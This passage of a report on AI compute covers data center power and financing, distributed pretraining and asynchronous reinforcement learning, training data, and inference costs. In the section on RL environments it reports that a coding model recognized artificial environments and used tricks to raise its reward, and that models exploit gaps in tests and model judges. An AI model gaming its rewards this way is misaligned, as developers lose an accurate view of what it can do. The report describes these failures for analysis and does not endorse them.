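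The new figure is based on the assumption that governments keep to their stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It also reflects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that such bottlenecks have kept its outlook almost unchanged since 2025, even though investment has soared.

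A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 114 gigawatts. If data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, as large AI sites typically do, the world's data centers would need 140 to 190 gigawatts of capacity in total, including those that run ordinary websites. Europe 2031's forecast implies about 220 gigawatts for AI alone at the end of 2029, so the two projections can't both be right.

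The chips on order suggest that the IEA's projection is too low. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the accelerators that companies will produce in 2026 need very roughly 40 gigawatts of data center capacity, including servers and cooling. At typical use they would consume 210 to 280 terawatt-hours a year, or about half of the increase that the IEA expects over five years. Some will replace older chips, and others will be stored until a site is ready. But in April the IEA projected that the electricity use of AI data centers would triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. For the IEA to be right, chip deliveries would have to slow sharply soon, or a large number of chips would have to stay in storage.

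The IEA's warning about particular places is more persuasive. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would need more electricity than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Outlook*. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI projects have a combined size of about 50 gigawatts, close to Britain's peak demand. Some of these projects will never open, but the rest will compete for the same few grids. The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of US data centers' electricity by 2030, so the turbine shortage will affect sites on the grid as well as those with their own generators.

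Morales concludes that grids, not chips, are the real bottleneck. That is true of many sites, but probably not of the world as a whole in 2026. If power were scarcer than chips worldwide, unused chips would be piling up, and buyers would have little reason to pay several times the old price for memory.

### Who pays for it?

*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 named funding as one of the main limits on US data centers, along with power, construction speed and immature technology. The IEA expects investors to spend about $4 trillion on data centers by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, according to 东方财富网. The IEA figure may be another underestimate. Bank of America forecasts spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion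 by 2028*. Even if annual spending stayed at the 2026 level, the total for 2026 through 2030 would be $5 trillion.

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the money left from their ordinary business after running costs. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of the five main hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once that happens, companies must cover the difference from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares. The IEA considers data center investment already too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. The pace of construction will therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn.

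*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on leading AI companies' computing power. It examines Anthropic, which rents nearly all its hardware, so the hardware's owners have to raise much of the money. Anthropic can also raise a great deal itself. Shortly after its stock market debut in November 2026, investors valued it at just under $2 trillion, according to TechCentral. The conclusion is plausible for Anthropic, but investors may not fund a company with weaker prospects as readily.

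OpenAI's accounts are less reassuring. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is too short to establish a trend, but with losses this large it needs either fast growth or investors willing to wait for profits.

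### How a shortage could turn into a glut

The companies most exposed to a change of mood are neoclouds, smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave that borrow money to buy AI chips and then rent them out. A glut could develop as follows:

1. During the shortage, chip companies sign long-term contracts for parts, and their suppliers build new factories.
2. AI companies' revenue grows more slowly than they planned, so they rent less new capacity.
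3. Lenders start to doubt that neoclouds can repay their debts, and charge them higher interest.
4. Neoclouds postpone orders for chips. Those in trouble resell their capacity for whatever they can get, which lowers rents for everyone.
5. With lower rents, new chips are a worse investment even for rich companies, and they cut their orders too.
6. The chip companies still have to take the parts they agreed to buy, just as the new factories open. Unsold stock builds up and prices fall.

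The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut* describes a similar chain, which begins with the neoclouds' borrowing costs. It puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers at about $390 billion, but its figures are only a rough guide because the news site, which uses AI to help write its articles, hasn't verified them.

Interest rates matter so much because chips lose value quickly and neoclouds have to repay the loans within a few years. A neocloud might, for example, borrow $1 billion for chips and repay $200 million a year. If it earns $400 million a year in rent and spends $100 million on power and staff, it has $100 million left for interest after the repayment. At 8% interest, it pays $80 million in the first year and keeps $20 million, but at 18% it pays $180 million and falls $80 million short.

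Rates like that now exist. The Culled Criterion reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded close to 18% in late November 2026. Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost nearly $10 a year per $100 of debt. If these figures are roughly right, lenders already see a serious risk that CoreWeave won't repay. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn would fit the second step if it lasts.

The later steps haven't happened. Memory makers are still selling their output well in advance, much of it under binding contracts. Demand was also growing very fast until recently. The IEA reported in April that the main AI providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. The main hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power and have large profitable businesses outside AI, so several neoclouds could fail without causing a general collapse in orders.

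Knuhtsen and colleagues add that a cancelled order for electrical equipment goes to the next buyer, because the queue is three to four years long. That is a good argument while the other buyers still have money. But the usual deposit to hold a place in the queue for onsite power equipment is only 10–15%, so if everyone lost access to credit at once, many buyers could cancel at little cost and the queue would shrink fast.

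A general glut therefore looks unlikely before 2028, when new memory factories should be in volume production and many purchase commitments will still be in force. A smaller glut could come sooner if a large neocloud failed and its creditors rented out the chips cheaply. Neither would take much existing computing power out of use, because a chip already paid for is worth running as long as the rent covers its electricity and upkeep. But either would slow the growth of computing power a year or two later, because companies would have decided not to build some data centers and chip factories.

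## How are training clusters and training data changing?

The largest AI data centers are growing somewhat faster than the world's stock of AI chips, but companies can do a growing share of their training outside those centers. Reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward, has parts that can run at different sites. It also needs a different kind of data from earlier methods, namely tasks whose results can be scored reliably.

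### The largest sites through 2028

In September 2024 the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By July 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, and the record for power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every ten months. Both rates are uncertain. Epoch AI calculated the power rate from only six record-setting dates, and when it varied its estimates of computing capacity within their margins of error, that growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

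Better chips explain the difference between the two rates. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and 2.3 times 1.4 is about 3.2. Individual sites vary widely because companies use different chips:

| Site and date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Papillion, August 2024 | 80,000 | 237 MW | 340 |
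| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 720 |
| Colossus 2, mid-2026 | 1.1 million | 946 MW | 1,160 |
| Meta Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1,676 MW | 2,200 |
| Amazon, Indiana, planned for March 2028 | 1.7 million | 1,925 MW | 880 |

By November 2026, Amazon's Indiana campus had overtaken Colossus 2 in power for computing equipment, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 probably still draws more in total, because Epoch AI normally adds 20% for cooling and other overhead at sites run by hyperscalers such as Amazon, and 40% at other sites such as Colossus 2.

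In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no other site to clearly exceed Colossus 2's computing capacity until the second half of 2027. It expected a Google site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and a site in Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November, followed by Hyperion in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but the trend line reaches about 5 million by the time Hyperion opens. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the largest site's capacity would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

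The three sites due to set records in 2028 fall further behind the trend, with only about half the power it predicts. The largest, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter. Including planned sites in the trend line slows growth to 1.5-fold a year, though Epoch AI considers this weak evidence. Epoch lists a planned site only after construction has started, so its list can't include a project that breaks ground in early 2027 and opens quickly. On the other hand, it lists OpenAI's New Mexico campus as opening in 2028, but the trouble over the campus's gas supply could delay it until 2029. Some slowdown seems likely, because the largest sites are the hardest to supply with power.

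These figures are for sites, and a site isn't always one training cluster. Colossus 2, for example, serves xAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. But if one developer used all of Hyperion for 100 days at 40% of its rated speed, it could carry out about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 250 times as many as in the recent large training run that Ostrovsky describes.

### Why pretraining keeps chips in step

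In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The developer runs many copies of the model side by side, each on its own group of chips. Every step of the training has three parts:

1. Each copy processes different text and calculates how every weight should change to improve its predictions.
2. The copies exchange these changes and average them.
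3. Every copy applies the average, so that all of them have the same weights again.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that this exchange is why companies normally train a large model in one data center. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, but a pretraining step normally takes seconds.

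Because every copy has to wait for the others, one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated such clusters to see how much of their time would go to useful work:

| Chips | One group, no adjustment for failures | One group that continues without the failed part | Eight independent groups |
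|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Real failure rates may differ, but by the same arithmetic, a developer gains more from splitting a larger cluster into groups that can keep running when others fail.

### Pretraining across several sites

DiLoCo, a training method from 2023, reduces traffic between sites by letting each site train alone for a number of steps and then send only the total change in its weights. If the sites exchange changes every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as if they did so every step. In 2025, Streaming DiLoCo reduced the peaks in traffic by sending the model in pieces while training continued. With both methods, all the sites still have to wait for the slowest.

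The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes most of the waiting. A central program combines the changes that have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. Groups that fail can rejoin later. Some waiting is still useful. Douillard and colleagues tested eight groups running at different speeds on two types of chip. When the program waited for all eight, the cluster spent only 84% of its time on useful work. When it waited for one, the cluster was always busy, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short extra wait, within the program's spare time, raised the score to 37.0 and kept every group busy.

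Quality fell only slightly in their larger tests. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks with eight groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. Models with up to 9 billion weights also did about as well with either method. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported using the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

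A training method can look harmless in a short test and still fail in a long one. Reddy simulated a model, far smaller than leading ones, whose sites rounded their updates to 4 bits per value. The rounding made the model's error 1.8% worse after 40 exchanges and 86% worse after 640, because the sites' copies slowly drifted apart. A simple correction removed this extra error. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also reports that quality falls when sites combine their changes less often, though earlier work found that DiLoCo can match ordinary training.

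Developers can also synchronize training across several sites if the links between them are fast enough. Google has trained one model this way across data centers, with a full copy of the model in each large group of chips, according to *multicluster training*, a collection of research notes. Epoch AI considers clusters that span several campuses uncommon so far. They will probably become more common by 2029, because two one-gigawatt sites are easier to connect to the grid than one two-gigawatt site.

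### How reinforcement learning spreads the work

RL is easier to divide because the model's attempts at different tasks don't depend on one another. Only updating the weights requires a tightly connected cluster. In the simplest arrangement, the serving chips run a batch of attempts while the training chips wait, and then wait while the training chips update the weights. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the AI infrastructure company Fireworks says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this leaves about half the capacity idle at any time.

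Asynchronous RL runs both halves at once:

1. Serving machines load the newest version of the model, say version 100, and give it tasks.
2. The model attempts each task several times. When Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2, one attempt could involve 50 rounds of writing code and using tools, and typically took five to ten minutes or longer.
3. A grader scores each finished attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
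4. The attempt goes into a pool, along with its score and the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
5. The trainer takes a batch from the pool and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This produces version 101.
6. The serving machines receive the new weights while the trainer starts on the next batch.

In step 5, a common method called GRPO compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, each pass counts as about +1.7 and each failure as about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

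The drawback of working asynchronously is outdated data. Suppose an attempt by version 100 takes 20 minutes and then waits 10 minutes in the pool. If the trainer produces a new version every five minutes, it will use the attempt to adjust version 106, which might have acted differently. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes these two delays because a developer can shorten the wait in the pool without making attempts faster. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that one batch can also mix attempts from several versions.

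The trainer can partly correct for this by comparing how likely the old and new versions are to choose each token. If version 100 chose a token with a probability of 40% and version 106 would choose it with 20%, the token counts half as much. The trainer also limits how much any one token can count. But the correction becomes less reliable as the versions get further apart. According to *ReFlow* (2026), training can become unstable if developers allow very old data, but machines sit idle waiting for slow attempts if they allow only slightly outdated data.

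Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured where training breaks down. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates the trainer made before the serving machines got new weights. To avoid collapse, the product of the two had to stay below a roughly constant limit, so doubling the number of updates between deliveries cut the highest safe learning rate by about half. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, so a model whose scores were rising could still collapse later.

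Song and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion weights and a basic form of GRPO without extra corrections. Better corrections make it possible to train on older data. The method in *COPC* (2026) stayed stable with data 64 updates old and trained 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous system. Dzhulgakov estimates that asynchronous training may lower the quality of updates by a few percent but gains far more by keeping all the chips busy. His company sells this kind of system, but the speedup in *COPC* is consistent with his estimate.

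Cursor trained Composer 2, whose base model has a trillion weights, across four clusters around the world. It made all the weight updates in one cluster and generated attempts in the others. When few people were using the previous Composer model, Cursor also borrowed some of the chips that served it. A full copy of the new weights took up a terabyte, but each update changed only some of them, so Cursor and Fireworks sent just the changes, in a file about a twentieth of the size. At 5 gigabits a second, that file takes about 80 seconds to send.

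Engineers disagree about how much of RL's computing power goes to generating attempts. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls it a myth that generation needs far more than training. He argues that in theory it needs only a third as many chips, because a training update involves three passes through the model and generating a token needs one. That ratio assumes very efficient generation, which is hard to achieve when a model writes long answers one token at a time. The chips that generate attempts can be older and in smaller groups, so companies can use capacity that is unsuitable for pretraining. Using scattered chips also makes it harder for regulators to identify a training run by looking for one big cluster.

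### How much computing power do AI labs use?

OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate by Epoch AI. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while Anthropic probably had at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use, because they also run cloud services and the systems that choose ads and posts. Together, the five companies' AI labs probably had less than half of the world total.

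OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their share of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Together the two companies had 15–20% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have roughly half to two thirds of it by the end of 2029. After that, they could grow only a little faster than the chip supply.

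The best figure for how a lab divides its computing power is for OpenAI, which in 2025 used half to serve users and half for research and training. That excludes the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. Including them would raise the share used for serving to about 60%, or at most 67%. If the split is even, Ostrovsky's figures imply that the final training of released models takes less than an eighth of the total.

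The share of chips used for serving may have grown since then. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and producing more output for paying customers takes more chips. RL also makes training and serving harder to separate, since Cursor has moved chips between answering customers and generating attempts for training within a day.

### Text from people and from models

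Most pretraining text comes from the web. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens that year. Much of the remaining text is repetitive or poorly written, so developers will run out of good text first, especially on specialized subjects.

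Cursor avoided the cost of pretraining by starting from Kimi 2.5, an openly available Chinese model. It then continued training on code and some web text, in amounts that Cassano compares to pretraining. The model learned common programming libraries and patterns from this training, but it learned to tell correct code from incorrect code only from RL.

Developers can also have a model write training text, such as textbook chapters or worked solutions. At 50 cents per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens of this synthetic text would cost $7.5 million, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Quality is a more serious limit than cost, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and overuse certain patterns. Synthetic text is therefore most useful when a test, a calculation or a stronger model can filter out the errors.

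### Tasks, experts and records of use

RL training requires environments, each of which combines a starting situation, an instruction, tools and an automatic grader. A coding environment might contain a program with a bug, a request to fix it, and tests that pass only if the bug is gone. Developers can use one environment for thousands of attempts, but it has to be at the right level of difficulty. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves.

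Environments also have to be realistic. Cassano reports that Composer sometimes recognized an artificial environment and tried tricks to earn a higher reward. Making the environment more like a real user's computer helps, but takes more engineering and more ordinary processors. Nvidia now sells a rack of 256 such processors for RL simulations and data preparation, according to *Nvidia Inference*, a set of reading notes on the company's 2026 announcements.

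Experts write tasks in fields such as law and medicine, where a program usually can't judge the whole answer. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes five hours to write a task and its scoring guide, each task costs $500, and 10,000 tasks would cost $5 million. A large AI company can easily afford that, but it may struggle to find enough people who can write tasks that the best models still fail. Someone or something also has to apply the scoring guide to every attempt.

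Records of real use show what people ask for, and they accumulate without anyone writing tasks. Dzhulgakov considers them an application company's most valuable resource. Privacy rules and customer contracts limit which records a company can use, and the records rarely show whether an answer was right. For example, a programmer may accept code that fails a week later. Some companies also update their models directly from live use, which creates other problems.

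Tasks with checkable answers scale more easily because the cost of scoring hardly grows with the number of attempts. If a model makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, a computer can test the million results cheaply. An expert who needed ten minutes for each result would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Developers can also produce checkable tasks automatically, for example by removing a function from a working program and keeping the tests for it.

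For open-ended work, such as a legal strategy or a research plan, developers can use another model as the judge. That solves the cost problem, but training then rewards any answer the judge rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. Models also learn to exploit gaps in tests, but an engineer who finds a gap can usually add a test to close it. It is much harder to write down what a judge of legal strategy got wrong. Models will therefore probably keep improving faster at programming and mathematics than at work whose quality people dispute.

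## What sets the cost of running a model?

A chip costs about the same per hour however many tokens it produces, so the cost of a token depends mainly on how many the chip can produce in that hour. On the same hardware, that number can vary thirtyfold depending on the speed each user gets.

### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition with every weight it uses. The chip first has to fetch those weights from HBM. Whether the arithmetic or the fetching takes longer depends on how many tokens can share one fetch.

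During prefill, the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can fetch each weight once and apply it to all the tokens. During decode, it has to finish each token before starting the next, so it has to fetch the weights again for each one.

Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as the H100. It reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, based on the figure for an eight-chip server in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. It can therefore do about 410 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With 8-bit weights, processing a 1,000-token prompt takes 2,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Generating a token for one user takes only two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time and only faster memory would speed up generation.

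Output is therefore much more expensive than input. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates that running DeepSeek R1 costs the cloud company Crusoe at most $0.23 per million input tokens and at most $2.96 per million output tokens.

Decode also has to read the KV cache. To choose the next token, the model compares its current position with all the earlier text. In each layer, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which it uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Without the cache, it would have to recalculate these for the whole text at every step. In a standard design, the size of the cache is:

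bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. A model with 60 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and one byte per number needs 122,880 bytes per token to store its keys and values, or about 1 gigabyte for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek R1 compresses them and needs roughly 500 megabytes for a prompt of that length, according to Patel and colleagues.

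The newer Kimi K3 goes further by replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size summary in about three quarters of its layers. In practice, its memory use still grows with the length of the text, because serving software saves a copy of the summary at intervals (every 32,000 tokens, for example) so it can resume from an earlier point.

### Many users or fast answers

Batching puts the idle arithmetic units to work. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many users. Suppose a server takes 10 milliseconds to read the weights, plus 0.2 milliseconds per user to read that user's KV cache and do the calculations:

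| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 ms | 98 | 98 |
| 50 | 20 ms | 50 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 50 ms | 20 | 4,000 |

Serving 50 users at once instead of one halves each user's speed but raises total output 25-fold. Going from 50 users to 200 raises total output by only another 60%, because each user has a separate KV cache and the server now spends most of its time reading these caches. All users in a batch must share the same weights, so a model trained for one customer loses much of the saving from batching.

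Engineers call the speed for each user interactivity and the total output throughput. SemiAnalysis measures both in its InferenceX speed tests. In one configuration, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. The cost follows from a simple formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

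At an assumed cost of $3 an hour, the two settings compare as follows:

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per GPU in an hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,900 | 21.2 million | $0.14 |
| 260 | 200 | 720,000 | $4.17 |

Answers that arrive ten times as fast cost about thirty times as much. The formula assumes the chip is always busy. If customers fill only half of its hours, fast and slow answers both cost twice as much.

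AI companies now let customers pay more for faster output. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Smaller batches are enough to explain the price, though some users assumed that the mode ran on new hardware. When Patel and colleagues raised the speed of DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 from 50 to 125 tokens per second, the cost rose about sevenfold, from $0.56 to around $4 per million output tokens. Opus is a different model, so the comparison is only approximate.

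### Why one user can't get 3,000 tokens a second

An eight-GPU B200 server can read 64 terabytes a second from memory. The Chinese model GLM-5 uses about 21 gigabytes of 4-bit weights for each token. A server with only one user should therefore be able to generate about 3,000 tokens a second (64,000 ÷ 21). In SemiAnalysis' tests with short prompts, the fastest result for conventional software was 256 tokens a second.

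Most of the gap comes from delays between calculations. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels. Each kernel has to start, wait for the other chips and write its result to memory before the next can begin. If a token took 1,000 kernels and each added 2 microseconds of delay, the delays alone would take 2 milliseconds and limit the server to 500 tokens a second, however fast its memory was. With a large batch, hundreds of users share the same delay, so it hardly matters.

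Each generation of GPU can read two to three times as much data per second as the last, but the wait before the first byte arrives has not become shorter, according to SemiAnalysis.

Software can remove some of the delay. TileRT, an open-source serving program, combines all the kernels into one that stays on the GPU for the entire answer. It reached 494 tokens a second with 8-bit weights, compared with a theoretical limit of about 1,500. With longer prompts of about 8,000 tokens, it reached 340, while the best conventional system reached 181.

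TileRT has serious limits, though. In August 2026 each server could handle only one request at a time, and engineers had to adapt the program to each model design. The version of GLM that SemiAnalysis tested was already a generation old.

### Getting more from the same chips

Operators can lower the cost per token in several ways without buying faster chips. Most of the measurements below come from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who tested close to 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia and AMD engineers helped tune the systems, but SemiAnalysis ran the tests itself. The prompts were random text and the servers didn't reuse earlier computation, so real costs are probably lower.

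The first method is to run prefill and decode on separate machines, because when the same chips do both, every new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. The prefill machines build the KV cache and send it to the decode machines. Sending DeepSeek R1's 500-megabyte cache takes about 10 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes a second.

The operator can also match the size of each group to the work. In the tests with long prompts, the best ratio of prefill groups to decode groups ranged from 4:1 when low cost mattered most to 1:4 when speed mattered most. On Nvidia's chips, separating prefill from decode raised total output per GPU at almost every speed. On AMD's MI355X it helped only at low speeds, probably because AMD's software was less mature.

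Prompt caching saves prefill work by keeping the KV cache after an answer is complete. If the next request begins with the same text, such as an earlier part of the conversation, the server only has to process the new text. The match has to start at the first token, because each key and value depends on everything before it. Changing one word near the top of a prompt can therefore make almost the whole cache useless. Operators keep the caches they need soonest in HBM and move others to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives, which hold more but take longer to read.

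Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, most of them in groups called experts. In each layer, a small program called a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. Every token also uses one shared expert and the model's other common parts. In total, a token uses 37 billion weights, so it takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all the weights would take.

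The saving in memory traffic shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens need different experts. With 32 users, a server reads more than half of the experts in each layer. Operators can offset this by spreading the experts over more GPUs. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 reduces the number of experts each GPU holds per layer from 32 to 4. Each expert then processes eight times as many tokens each time a GPU reads it, and each GPU has more memory left for KV caches.

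This requires very fast links between chips, which is a large part of why Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in one rack. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a 72-GPU rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a GPU of the same generation in an 8-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage had nearly disappeared and the rack cost more per token, because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

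Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision reduces the data the chip has to read. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves it, from 42 to 21 gigabytes per token for GLM-5. In SemiAnalysis' tests with short prompts, the fastest conventional system reached 256 tokens a second with 4-bit weights and 136 with 8-bit. The effect on quality is less certain. DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower with 4-bit weights, but the test was a set of school mathematics problems that good models nearly always solve, so it probably wouldn't reveal a loss of quality on harder work.

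Speculative decoding is another way to use the idle arithmetic. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If the small model predicts four tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those and corrects the fourth, producing four tokens in roughly the time of one. In a variant called multi-token prediction, the large model makes the predictions itself, using a few extra parts trained for the purpose.

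In one test of DeepSeek R1, multi-token prediction, which guesses a few tokens ahead, cut the cost from $0.25 to $0.06 per million tokens. At 150 tokens per second per user, it cut the cost 21-fold, from $2.35 to $0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy. This was probably because it let the operator use much larger batches at a speed the system could otherwise reach only with tiny ones. The saving is smaller for slow, cheap service, because large batches leave less of the chip's computing capacity idle.

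Combining these methods doesn't always multiply their gains. AMD's MI355X performed well with some of them individually, but poorly when Patel and colleagues combined separate machines, widely spread experts and 4-bit weights. Better software can change such results quickly. The MI355X's output for DeepSeek R1 almost doubled in under two months at the same speed per user. The older H200 didn't improve in four months because its software was already close to the hardware's limit.

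### Chips built for one phase

A chip can avoid most of the wait for memory if it keeps the model in SRAM, which is part of the processor. SRAM is far faster than HBM but takes up much more space. Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole wafer, fits 44 gigabytes of SRAM on each, less than a sixth of the HBM in one Nvidia B300. But the processor can read that memory at 21,000 terabytes a second, more than 300 times as fast as an eight-GPU B200 server reads HBM.

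Nvidia has its own SRAM system, Groq 3 LPX, based on technology from the startup Groq. *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it went into full production in August 2026. One rack contains 256 processors with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, so even a small model must be split across many chips, which constantly exchange results.

Peddie's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* gives the time for one exchange of data between chips as A + N/B, where A is a fixed delay, N the amount of data and B the bandwidth. If the delay is 2 microseconds and a chip sends 10 kilobytes at 100 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 2.1 microseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would save only 0.05 microseconds. To reduce the delay, Groq uses a program that works out, before the model runs, the exact clock cycle in which each piece of data will move,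 so the chips never have to check whether a link is free.

Nvidia reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a median speed of 3,431 tokens per second with a prompt of 100,000 tokens. An answer of 5,000 tokens takes 1.5 seconds at that speed, compared with 83 seconds at the 60 tokens per second that Nvidia considers typical of popular agent tools. The test was independent, but it ran on a system in Nvidia's data center, and speed alone isn't enough to work out the cost per token.

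The model in the test, Gemma 4 31B, was also small enough to fit in one rack. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each they take up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill 11 racks. Nvidia suggests three ways to combine LPX with its ordinary Vera Rubin racks:

- The GPUs do the prefill and LPX does the decode, which requires the whole model to fit in SRAM.
- The GPUs keep the KV cache and do the comparisons with earlier text, while LPX does the rest of each layer's work. The two racks exchange data several times for every token.
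- LPX runs a small model that guesses tokens, and the GPUs check the guesses with the large model.

The last of these looks the most practical for very large models, because only the small model has to fit in SRAM. Nvidia's speed figure for a 2-trillion-weight model is only a projection. Peddie considers it unclear what the system's costs are, what range of models it can run and how busy customers can keep it.

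SemiAnalysis makes a good case for ordinary GPUs, which an operator can switch between prefill, cheap decode and fast decode within hours as demand changes. A company that buys specialized racks fixes the split between them when it places the order, and changing it later takes months of moving equipment and cables. If the company misjudges demand, it either leaves expensive machines idle or turns away the customers who pay most. Xiaomi and Z.ai, the company behind GLM, both sell a fast service that runs TileRT on GPUs.

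TileRT is still much slower than LPX. It runs GLM-5 at 340 tokens a second, while LPX runs Gemma 4 31B at more than 3,000. GLM-5 uses somewhat more weights per token, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Specialized racks will therefore probably find buyers among companies whose customers pay a lot for speed, while most inference continues to run on GPUs. A continuing memory shortage would help LPX because its processors don't need HBM.

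### The rise and fall of Rubin CPX

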